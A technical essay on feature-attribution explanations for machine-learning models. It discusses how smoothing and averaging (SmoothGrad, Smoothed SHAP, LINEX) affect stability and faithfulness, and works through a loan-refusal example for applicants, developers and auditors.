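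### Which model makes the decision

Some of these methods change the model used to make decisions about people, while others explain a stand-in that is never used for those decisions. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the stand-in a surrogate and the resulting mismatch an explanation gap.

| Method | Model that the explanation describes | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over noisy inputs | The averaged model | Unchanged, unless the averaged model also makes the decisions |
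| Multiplicative smoothing | The average over random deletions | Must be the averaged model for the guarantee to apply |
| Sampled stability rate | The original model | Unchanged |
| Softplus swap, NoiseGrad | A smoothed copy or ensemble | Unchanged |
| Adversarial training, internal filter, R2ET | The retrained network | Replaced by the retrained network |

A lender who averages over noise can use $f_\sigma$ for its decisions too, so that the explanations describe the model that makes them. Each decision then takes 100 runs of the model instead of one, and the lender has to fix the random draws. With fresh noise each time, the average for an applicant at the cut-off would vary by about 0.05 between repeated calculations, enough to approve her one day and reject her the next. Multiplicative smoothing avoids this variation because its 64 masks give an exact average.

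Even then, the lender has to turn the averaged score into a yes or a no. Applicants earning $49,999 and $50,001 get averaged scores of 0.4996 and 0.5004, and nearly identical attributions. If the lender approves scores of at least 0.5, only the second applicant gets the loan.

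## What averaging does to faithfulness

A lender could make its attributions perfectly stable by sending every applicant the same list, whatever its model did. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own stability measure, max-sensitivity. They also point out that an explanation may vary because the model does, so making the explanation more stable could make it less faithful.

To test this, they use infidelity. Let $I$ be a random change that a user subtracts from the input. Then

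$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

For a gradient, the product $I^\top\phi$ is the predicted change in output, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual change. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between them, so lower is better.

A correct gradient can do very badly on this measure. At 50,000 dollars, the gradient of the lender's rippled score is 0.324 points per dollar, so it predicts that an applicant with 1,000 dollars less would score 324 points lower, but she would actually score only 10 points lower. An explainer that returned zero for everyone would be off by only 10 points, and one that returned 0.01 for everyone would be exactly right. A constant explanation can therefore be informative when the model is almost linear, but it fails where the model responds differently to different inputs.

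### Small changes and large changes

Infidelity depends on which changes the user tests. Yeh and colleagues derive the attribution with the lowest infidelity for any distribution of $I$, and several familiar explainers are special cases. If $I$ moves one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the best attribution is the gradient. If $I$ sets random groups of features to zero, weighted as in Kernel SHAP, the best attribution gives the Shapley values.

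SmoothGrad is also a special case. Suppose $I$ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every feature. Least squares then gives

$$\phi^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr]}{s^2} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x - I)\bigr].$$

The last step is the integration by parts that linked C-LIME to SmoothGrad, which holds for Lipschitz models. No attribution predicts the effects of Gaussian changes better than SmoothGrad with noise of the same width and unlimited copies.

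For the rippled function $x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ at $x = 0$, the gradient is 6, and SmoothGrad gives 4.03 with $\sigma = 0.01$ and 1.06 with $\sigma = 0.03$. The table shows each attribution's typical error, the square root of its infidelity.

| Standard deviation of the change | Gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.01 | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.0019 | 0.0049 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
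| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.036 |

For input changes of about 0.001, the output moves by about 0.006, and the smoother attribution fails to capture most of that. For input changes of about 0.1, the gradient's typical error is several times the change. In the middle row, a little smoothing helps, but too much is worse than none.

Whether averaging reduces faithfulness therefore has no single answer, even for one function at one input. Sarpong and Commey similarly place the real tension between fidelity at the point itself and fidelity averaged over the neighbourhood defined by the test changes.

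A gradient can also miss one of several features. Yeh and colleagues construct a continuous function of $a$ and $b$ whose gradient alternates between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in narrow diagonal stripes. At $(20, 11.9)$ the function equals 16 and its gradient is $(1, 0)$, which suggests that $b$ is irrelevant. However, raising $b$ by 4, to 15.9, increases the function to 18. The gradient averaged over a very large neighbourhood is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which predicts this increase of 2 almost exactly.

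Averaging can't improve an attribution that is already the best one for the changes being tested. If those changes are the ones that make exact Shapley values optimal, Smoothed SHAP can at best be as faithful as the ordinary Shapley values at the input, and the bias derived earlier only reduces its faithfulness.

### When smoothing lowers both measures

Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about a smoothed attribution $\phi_k$, which averages $\phi$ over neighbours $z$ of the input with weights $k(x,z)$ that add up to 1. The theorem on stability is

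$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi_k, f, x, r) \le \int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, f, z, r)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

The smoothed attribution is at least as stable at an input as the original is, on average, at nearby points. The proof requires the neighbourhood to move with the input, so it covers SmoothGrad but not Smoothed SHAP, whose data points stay fixed. In the earlier two-point dataset, Smoothed SHAP changed up to 12.5 times as fast as the ordinary Shapley value, which could not happen if the inequality held for Smoothed SHAP.

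For infidelity, a guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. Write $R(x) = f(x) - f(x-I)$ for the model's response at $x$. The error from using a neighbour's attribution at $x$ has two parts:

$$I^\top\phi(z) - R(x) = \bigl[I^\top\phi(z) - R(z)\bigr] + \bigl[R(z) - R(x)\bigr].$$

Let $A$, $B$ and $D$ be the root mean squares of the left side and the two brackets, taken over all changes and weighted neighbours. $B^2$ is then the average infidelity in the neighbourhood. The triangle inequality gives $A \le B + D$. If $C_1 = D^2/A^2$ is below 1, it follows that

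$$A^2 \le \frac{B^2}{(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2}.$$

For any one change $I$, the smoothed attribution's error is the average of the left side over the neighbours. Let $C_2$ be the mean square of that average divided by $A^2$. The infidelity of the smoothed attribution is then $C_2A^2$, so

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

The published theorem has $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$ in the denominator and uses the largest values of $C_1$ and $C_2$ over all inputs. Yeh and colleagues state it for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.71), but the denominator is positive only for $C_1$ below $\tfrac14$. Above $\tfrac14$, the theorem would limit infidelity to a negative number, which is impossible. The version derived here works for any $C_1$ below 1 and is always tighter. With $C_1 = 0.16$ and $C_2 = 0.3$, for example, the published factor is 1.5, which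 does not guarantee an improvement, while the version here gives 0.83, which does.

$C_1$ is small when the attribution varies much more between neighbours than the model's responses do. $C_2$ never exceeds 1, and it is small when the neighbours' errors have opposite signs and cancel.

The rippled function meets both conditions if the test changes are large. At $x = 0$, with test changes of about 0.1 and $\sigma = 0.03$, $C_1$ is about 0.03 and $C_2$ is about 0.01. The plain gradient has an average infidelity of 0.128 in the neighbourhood. The smoothed gradient has an infidelity of 0.0013, below its bound of 0.0019.

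If the changes are only about 0.001, the gradient is almost perfect at every neighbour. The error from using a neighbour's attribution then comes almost entirely from differences in the model's responses, so $C_1$ is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Smoothing did harm in this case, as the table showed.

Even a factor below 1 doesn't guarantee an improvement at the input, because the theorem compares the smoothed attribution's infidelity with the average infidelity over the neighbourhood. Yeh and colleagues say that this average is usually very close to the infidelity at the input. The two aren't close at $x = 0.0157$ in the rippled function, where the gradient happens to equal the trend's slope, so smoothing has almost nothing to improve.

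They also prove that an attribution much less stable than the model must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. If the model responds in nearly the same way at two inputs but the attributions for those inputs predict very different responses, at least one prediction must be wrong.

### Results on image classifiers

Yeh and colleagues measured both quantities on 50 images per dataset. They scaled every map to the same length before computing max-sensitivity, so smoothing couldn't lower it just by shrinking the attributions. The table shows the results for plain gradients and for gradients multiplied by the input, before and after smoothing.

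| | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Smoothing never made either measure worse in this table, which is good evidence that improving one doesn't require worsening the other. But Yeh and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they claim that smoothing improved both measures for every explainer and dataset. On CIFAR-10 the gradient's max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15, and on ImageNet infidelity improved only a tiny amount. Yeh and colleagues also give no error bars.

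The tests also used large changes. For plain gradients on MNIST, each change replaced the whole image with a noisy blank one, and for the other rows, each change removed random squares. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a smoothed map still describes how the network responds to a small change.

The infidelity calculation also hides errors of scale. To make the comparison between explainers fair, it first multiplies each attribution by whatever factor gives the lowest infidelity. A map with the right proportions but every value six times too large would therefore score as well as a correct one. The difference matters to an applicant who wants to know how many points an extra dollar is worth.

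Smoothing improved faithfulness only up to a point. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. The rippled function shows the same pattern for changes of about 0.01. A user who picks the radius with the most stable maps will therefore smooth too much.

The most faithful explanation was also not always the most stable. On ImageNet, the attribution that minimised infidelity for the removal of squares had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for smoothed gradients, but its max-sensitivity was 1.33, higher than the unsmoothed gradient's.

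Smoothing improves faithfulness less when the network is already smooth. Gradient × input had an infidelity of 2.42 on an ordinary MNIST network and 0.36 on an adversarially trained one, where SmoothGrad lowered it only to 0.35. Part of the difference between the networks may come from the size of their outputs, since infidelity is measured in squared units of output.

### What people learned from the maps

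Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network to rely on the animal and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people saw a picture, a prediction and an explanation, and had to say which half the network had used. Each person did this for both networks with each of four explanation methods.

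| Explainer | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Infidelity-optimal explanation | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing between two possible answers would be right half the time, so the first three explainers gave no measurable help. Each percentage comes from 32 answers, so the difference between 47% and 50% is one answer. Smoothing lowered infidelity by about a third but did not help people identify what the network relied on.

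The optimal explanation succeeded partly because its designers computed it by removing the left or the right half of the picture, which is exactly the distinction that people had to make. The experiment supports matching the explanation to the reader's question. It is weaker evidence that lower infidelity helps in general, especially if a user doesn't know beforehand which changes matter.

### Settings in which smoothing hurts

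Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, evaluated methods that smooth either the explanation or the model's decision surface. They found that smoothed explanations were better than plain gradients in some settings and worse in others. Smoothing protected mainly against additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel, and combining these with other attacks could still manipulate the explanations.

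SmoothGrad's stability bound limits how much the attribution map can change between two images, based on the straight-line distance between them. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel makes little difference to a viewer, but the shifted image can be far from the original by this measure, so the bound allows the map to change a great deal.

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) uses simple functions to show that wider noise can also reduce faithfulness without improving robustness. The paper defines faithfulness as closeness to the gradient at the input, and robustness as a small average squared difference between the attributions of different inputs. For $f(x) = x^3$, wider noise reduced faithfulness and left robustness unchanged, while for $f(x) = e^x$ it reduced both.

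Both results follow from averaging the slopes with noise of width $\sigma$:

$$3x^2 \;\to\; 3x^2 + 3\sigma^2, \qquad e^x \;\to\; e^{\sigma^2/2}\,e^x.$$

For the cubic, smoothing adds the same amount to every attribution, so the differences between them stay the same. For the exponential, it multiplies every attribution by the same factor, 1.65 when $\sigma = 1$, so the differences grow by that factor too. Smoothing stabilises attributions that rise and fall within the neighbourhood, but not ones that only curve upwards. The general bound on SmoothGrad doesn't conflict with this, because it applies only to models whose slope is bounded, and neither function's slope is.

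If faithfulness means closeness to the gradient at the input, then any departure from the gradient counts as a loss. Consider two neighbouring inputs of the rippled function with gradients 6 and $-4$. An explainer that balances the two aims could choose attributions $w_1$ and $w_2$ to minimise

$$(w_1 - 6)^2 + (w_2 + 4)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1 - w_2)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ it returns the gradients. With $\lambda = 2$ it returns 2 and 0, and as $\lambda$ grows both attributions approach 1, the slope of the trend. Bringing them closer together raises the first two terms, even though the value 1 predicts the effect of a large change far better than either gradient. Tadesse and colleagues built their method, POE, on this kind of sum so that the user can set the balance directly instead of adjusting a noise width, whose effects are hard to predict.

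Their definition also helps to reconcile Yeh and colleagues' results with Tan and Tian's proof that SmoothGrad trades faithfulness for robustness. The two groups used "faithfulness" for different measures. Tadesse and colleagues note that Tan and Tian's measure amounts to matching the gradient when the test changes are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean.

The appropriate measure depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when they audited a model for compliance, and with robust ones when they reasoned about what would happen in new cases.

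### Maps that stop distinguishing between models

A faithful explanation should change when the model does. Yeh and colleagues randomized the final layer of a ResNet-50 and compared the attribution maps before and after. Smoothing lowered the rank correlation between the two maps from 0.17 to 0.10 for signed gradients, which is slightly better, but raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 for absolute values, which people often display. Dropping the signs affected the correlation much more than smoothing did.

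*SAM* (2020) averages an ordinary ResNet's gradients over up to 800 noisy copies of the input and measures how closely the result resembles a robust ResNet's plain gradient. The two maps become more alike as more copies are averaged, even though they come from different classifiers. The paper warns that such maps could mislead users.

Similarity alone doesn't prove that the smoothed map is wrong. Extra copies reduce sampling error, and two networks that have learned similar broad trends should look more alike without that error. But smoothing would also remove the evidence a reader needs to tell which network has erratic slopes. Bacha and George, who smooth their own maps, say it is uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the learned model or only the limits of the attribution method.

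### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests, the loss of faithfulness varied but was mostly small. Bhusal and colleagues, whose filter blurs a network's internal maps during adversarial training, measured faithfulness in March 2026 with a pixel-removal test called ROAD. The test first removes the pixels that the attribution map ranks highest and records how fast accuracy falls. A higher score means that the attribution map identified pixels the network needed.

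| | Adversarial training | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Gradient, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNette | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the added stability doesn't reduce faithfulness. That holds for the gradient maps, but integrated gradients became slightly less faithful on two of the three datasets. The two columns also describe different networks, so a higher score can mean either a better map or a network whose accuracy falls more easily when pixels are removed.

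*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a formula to soften the network's on–off decisions while computing the explanation, which makes the explanation smoother without repeated runs on noisy copies of the input. A variant that refines the result step by step had particularly strong infidelity scores. The paper also combines the method with SmoothGrad and treats the two as complementary, on the view that meaningful directions may be clearer in local averages than in the gradient at one point.

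Hanxiao Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, also found that smoothing explanations with SmoothGrad significantly improved how well they carry over to other inputs. This is useful for readers who apply one person's explanation to similar people, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is right about the person who received it.

### An alternative to averaging

An average attribution can be positive even when the feature lowers the output for many neighbours. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more cautious method, LINEX, which keeps a feature only if its local effect has a consistent sign, and then reports the smaller estimate of its size.

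LINEX starts from altered copies of the input, as LIME does, and draws two random samples from them, called environments. Each environment has its own linear formula, and the attribution is the sum of the two. LINEX adjusts the formulas in turn, each time making the sum fit that environment's sample as closely as possible without letting any coefficient in the formula exceed a limit $\gamma$ in size.

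Suppose that $\gamma = 5$ and that the best coefficients for a feature are 3 in one environment and 1 in the other. The first environment raises its coefficient to increase the sum, and the second lowers its own to reduce it, until the first reaches its limit of 5. The second then settles at $-4$, and the sum is 1, the smaller of the two estimates. If the best coefficients are 3 and $-1$, both environments end at their limits, 5 and $-5$, and the sum is 0. Averaging would give 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the sum always follows this pattern with two environments if the features vary independently and the separate penalty on the total size of the coefficients is loose enough. They argue that the more cautious values suit people who plan to act on an explanation.

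How well LINEX detects a change of sign depends on how the environments differ. In the experiments, both environments were random samples from the same set of altered copies. For the rippled function at $x = 0$, with copies spread over 0.03, lines fitted to the two samples would both have slopes near 1, so LINEX would report a value near 1, although the model's slope is negative at 44% of inputs. With environments sampled this way, LINEX tests whether the average effect is clearly different from zero, which is a weaker condition than a constant sign. Drawing the environments from different parts of the neighbourhood would make the test stricter.

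Dhurandhar and colleagues compared LINEX with LIME and with an average of LIME's explanations across the environments. All three methods used random copies on the iris-flower data.

| | LIME | Averaged LIME | LINEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error at the explained input | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Prediction error with a neighbour's explanation | 0.132 | 0.077 | 0.052 |
| Difference between neighbours' attributions | 0.319 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
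| Agreement in sign (1 is complete) | 0.646 | 0.704 | 0.802 |

Both averaging and LINEX made explanations more stable and more accurate for neighbours, without making them less accurate at the input itself. LINEX did better than averaging in every row, though the differences in the first row are well within the standard errors.

On pictures of clothing, LINEX had a prediction error of 0.100, compared with 0.001 for MeLIME, a version of LIME that uses the same kind of realistic altered copies. On film reviews, the error was 0.053 for LINEX and 0.029 for MeLIME. Across all datasets and measures, LINEX was significantly better in 21 of 40 comparisons and significantly worse in five. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that LINEX still picked out the salient parts of the clothing pictures and ignored superfluous ones. But if the model used the superfluous parts, a faithful explanation should include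 them.

The same difficulty affects the practical trial of LINEX. A financial institution used it to explain why a model with about 91% accuracy had flagged certain invoices as fraudulent. The institution's experts found that the attributions made sense, especially their signs, in 913 of 1,000 cases. For example, a low score on a country-risk index should raise suspicion, and LINEX usually gave the index a negative coefficient, while LIME often gave it a positive one.

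The experts were judging whether the explanations agreed with their knowledge of fraud. Sarpong and Commey, citing Jacovi and Goldberg, distinguish this plausibility from faithfulness. If the model did become more suspicious of some invoices as the index rose, LIME's implausible sign would have been correct, and the experts would have had a reason to repair the model.

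## Whether an unstable model should get a stable explanation

Accurate attributions for an erratic model will be erratic too. One view is that this instability is informative, and that averaging the attributions hides a defect the reader should see.

In the paper that introduced SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues concede that noisy maps might be "faithful descriptions of what the network is doing", with pixels scattered seemingly at random being central to its decision. But they conjecture that the noise comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the gradient, which would make a local average of the gradient more meaningful than its value at one point.

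Both sides agree that the slope really fluctuates, but they disagree about whether the fluctuations matter. Fluctuations too small to change any decision matter little to someone who wants the trend, while someone who gets a worse result because of a sudden jump in the model's output cares mainly about that jump.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026) holds that an explanation must be faithful if people use it as evidence of why a model behaved as it did. Its example is a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the diagnosis rested on a speck in the scan, an average over scans without the speck could hide that from her.

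*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues in the other direction, that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, though it grants that the link may depend on how one measures faithfulness. But stability alone can't establish faithfulness, as the example of the lender with one list for everybody showed. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* scores an explainer by $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation under small, ordinary disturbances. It offers this index only as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

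Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that a robust method must give similar explanations for similar cases and also, with rare exceptions, different explanations for different cases. A case is an input together with its output. Attributions should therefore differ across a jump in the output, but not where only the slope changes. By this standard, the gradient of the rippled function is too erratic, and a method that smoothed over the lender's cut-off would be too stable.

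### An answer that depends on the use

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be robust when the model isn't. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise. The object matters in every image, but the background pixels that matter vary from one image to the next. They ask whether the explanation should include those noisy pixels.

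They think there is probably no absolute answer. Someone debugging the model wants to trace the output back to everything that influenced it, including the background. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it represents needs to know which aspects of the input the model uses consistently across similar inputs. For the second purpose, they suggest, the explanation may have to be more robust than the model.

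Researchers are similarly divided over how SHAP should replace absent features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested the two reference distributions on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to the population average in order of their Shapley values. Ranking features with the marginal reference, which credits only features the model uses, lowered the predicted risk much more. The second task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. There the conditional reference, which shares credit among correlated features, found more of the right genes. Chen and colleagues conclude that a refused applicant needs attributions that are true to the model, while a biologist needs ones that are true to the data.

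However, consistency across nearby inputs doesn't show that a model has learned something true about the world. If every scan from one ward carries the same stamp, a model can rely on the stamp as consistently as on the tumour, and averaging will keep both.

### Hancox-Li's argument from real patterns

The fullest defence of robustness comes from Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*. It runs roughly as follows:

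1. An explanation can have different objects. It may describe only how a model turns inputs into outputs, or also how the model captures real patterns in the world.
2. Scientists and philosophers have long treated robustness as evidence that a result is real. A result that survives small changes in the data doesn't depend on measurement error, and one that several partly independent methods reach doesn't depend on the assumptions of any one of them.
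3. An explanation is a result of this kind. Insofar as we want it to reveal real patterns, we should want it to be robust.
4. We want real patterns more often than it seems, including when we generate hypotheses, improve a model or justify a decision to the person it affects.

The second step relies on this calculation: if two independent methods are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong only 4% of the time. But LIME and SHAP applied to the same model are not independent in this way, because they share the model and all its faults.

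Hancox-Li's main example of non-robustness involves the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where many models predict about equally well but work differently inside. Hancox-Li cites a study by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin of reoffending data associated with the risk tool COMPAS. Among almost equally accurate models, those that relied less on criminal history relied more on race, and vice versa. If an organisation picks a model in which race hardly matters, an explanation may be accurate for that model but give little evidence of whether race matters in the data.

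This freedom creates a moral hazard, because an organisation that knows which explanations the public likes can choose a model, or an approximation of one, to produce them. Hancox-Li describes an experiment on bail decisions in which participants found explanations much more acceptable when they left out race and gender, although all the explanations came from the same black box and matched its predictions about equally well.

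Local averaging solves only part of this problem. The models $x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ and $x - 0.05\sin(100x)$ approximate the pattern $x$ equally well, but their gradients at $x = 0$ are 6 and $-4$. With noise of standard deviation 0.03, SmoothGrad gives 1.06 and 0.94, both close to the pattern's slope of 1. Averaging doesn't help when two features are equal in every record and one model returns the first while another returns the second. These models make identical predictions on the data, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ everywhere, so averaging over inputs leaves them unchanged.

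*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem about the second kind of disagreement. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to the models, the same for all of them, and complete. A single ranking must either contradict one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

The argument is weaker when an erratic model decides people's cases. One of Hancox-Li's complaints about LIME and SHAP is that their explanations change between neighbouring inputs, although we normally expect a black box to process such inputs in similar ways. That expectation is false for an erratic model. The real pattern may be that higher incomes go with fewer defaults, even though a particular applicant was refused because of a fault in the model.

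Hancox-Li allows that real patterns may not matter if the only aim is accountability for how the model processed someone's data, though he adds in a footnote that some kinds of accountability require a model grounded in reality. He also observes that people who have been denied something tend to hear an explanation as a justification. This counts against averaging here, because an averaged attribution would offer the applicant a sensible pattern as the justification for a decision that departed from it. If the model is at fault, she should be told that her refusal has no such justification.

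### One refusal and three readers

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants an average score of 500, and the lender approves scores of at least 500. Applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000 dollars. Each extra 1,000 dollars of income adds 10 points, but a fault in the model subtracts 60 points for incomes from 52,000 up to 54,000 dollars. One applicant earns 53,800 dollars, and her credit history adds 10 points.

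The table compares her with two people who have the same history. The averaged attribution uses nearby incomes, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars.

| Income | Score | Decision | Shapley value of income | Averaged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $51,900 | 530 | Approved | +20 | +11 |
| $53,800 | 489 | Refused | −21 | +30 |
| $54,100 | 552 | Approved | +42 | +33 |

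The applicant may first ask why the lender refused her. The point attribution shows that income took off 21 points and history added 10, which makes 489. In the averaged list, income adds 30 points and the total is 540, which is an approval. The European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of a decision, as Günther and colleagues explain in their legal analysis of explanation cards. A list that adds up to the opposite decision probably would not meet that standard.

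She will next want to know what to change, and neither list is much help. The negative point value could suggest that she earn less, which is absurd but would work, because she would score 511 with the average income of 50,000 dollars. The averaged value describes how income counts for people around her and doesn't show that 200 dollars more would be enough. Even the slope, averaged or not, suggests a raise of just over 1,000 dollars.

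A loan applicant needs to know that the lender would approve her with an income of 54,000 dollars or more if nothing else changed. Günther and colleagues give a card with this kind of information for a loan model trained on German credit data. According to the card, an applicant should build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount is also guaranteed to work as long as he doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job could alter the result.

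Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some continuous models no attribution can both change continuously and always point in a direction that helps the user. The faulty score shows why if applicants can change their income by up to 1,500 dollars either way. An applicant earning 52,100 dollars can then get approved only by lowering their income, and one earning 53,900 only by raising it. An attribution that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero for some applicant between them, who could have been approved by changing their income in either direction.

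The conflict disappears here if only raises count as advice, but it also arises in ordinary models. For $f(x) = x^2$, SmoothGrad returns $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, although a step in either direction would raise the output. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a photo checker that squares the difference in brightness between a person and the background. For one rejected photo, the SmoothGrad map was blank, even though darkening the background would have fixed the problem. When the aim is to help the user change a decision, they put that ahead of robustness. They also suggest giving the user a set of possible directions instead of one, since a set can change more gradually than a single direction.

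The developer wants to know whether the model works as intended, and the point attributions show the fault. Income's Shapley value drops from +21 to −39 as income passes 52,000 dollars, then jumps from −19 to +41 at 54,000. The averaged value rises smoothly from +12 to +32 over the same range, so a developer who looked only at averages would probably leave the fault in place.

The average is more useful for planning the next version, because it shows that higher incomes generally raise the score. Hancox-Li makes this point against Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's narrower idea of debugging. Developers need an exact account of a model to check its arithmetic, but to improve its accuracy they need some idea of which patterns are real.

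The auditor has to check both the lender's general policy and its treatment of individual applicants. The average shows whether the lender broadly rewards income. To see whether near-identical applicants get similar treatment, the auditor has to compare both the point values and the scores across neighbours. Schuster and Boge warn that a method which gives the same explanation to similar inputs with clearly different outputs can conceal the model's vulnerability, while an erratic method can exaggerate the model's sensitivity to minor changes.

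The auditor also shouldn't let the lender choose the width of the average. The applicant's income attribution turns positive once the standard deviation exceeds about 500 dollars, so the lender can remove an awkward reason by widening the average, without changing any decisions. Hancox-Li describes the same moral hazard in the choice of model.

Some jumps are justified. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) recommends that a lender who uses a model to accept or reject applications explain the yes-or-no decision rather than the probability behind it. Shapley values for that decision are discontinuous, even if the probability is smooth. Any lender with a cut-off therefore has at least one jump, usually for a reason. The auditor has to find out whether there is also a reason for the jump at 52,000 dollars, because attributions cannot show this.

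### Reporting the average with its spread

One compromise is to report the averaged attribution together with how much the individual values vary, but high variation does not necessarily indicate a fault. In the loan case, the income attributions around the applicant have an average of +30 and a standard deviation of 56. Without the fault, the standard deviation would still be 50, because people with higher incomes get higher attributions.

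It is better to fit a straight line through the neighbours' attributions and report the spread around it. The spread is 22 points with the fault and zero without it. A plot of the individual values would be better still, because it would show where the fault is.

The spread also doesn't show which side of the jump the applicant is on. About 16% of the weight in her average falls on incomes in the faulty range, and her own income is in that range. The averaged value and its spread can therefore supplement her own point attribution but not replace it.

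A more basic limitation is that a spread describes only the neighbours in the sample. If the fault were 20 dollars wide and close to her income, 50 neighbours drawn with the same weights would all miss it 92% of the time. In those cases, the reported spread around the line would be zero.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave on a random sample of inputs, beyond those the prediction already rules out. The gradient is informative for linear functions because the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole function. If the functions can also have wiggles, however small, the gradient becomes uninformative, because a wiggle can give the function any slope at the explained point without changing its output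 at the sampled points. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and collecting a finite number of explanations doesn't solve the problem.

A gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee that it stays nearly the same throughout some region, and Günther and colleagues later proved a similar result for SHAP. In the loan case, the lender could state that income subtracts between 19 and 39 points for everyone who earns between 52,000 and 54,000 dollars. That statement is stable and true of the model, though it would embarrass the lender. But only someone with access to the model can verify such a guarantee, and for a very erratic model the regions may be too small to be useful.

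The population can also change. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a simplified explanation can fit the original data well but fail after a shift towards rare cases where it is wrong. The faulty range contains only 2% of the lender's applicants. If a wage agreement moved a third of all applicants into that range, an average computed beforehand would misrepresent how the model treats them.

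The same paper recommends using a collection of explanations instead of one, and Hancox-Li similarly favours summaries of how much a feature's importance varies among good models. Such a summary would show disagreement between models, which a spread over neighbouring inputs leaves out. But it may not reassure anyone. Hancox-Li mentions a study in which people could explore several explanations of a model and largely did not trust the tool. That distrust may be justified if the model is erratic, but a refused applicant still has to decide what to do next.
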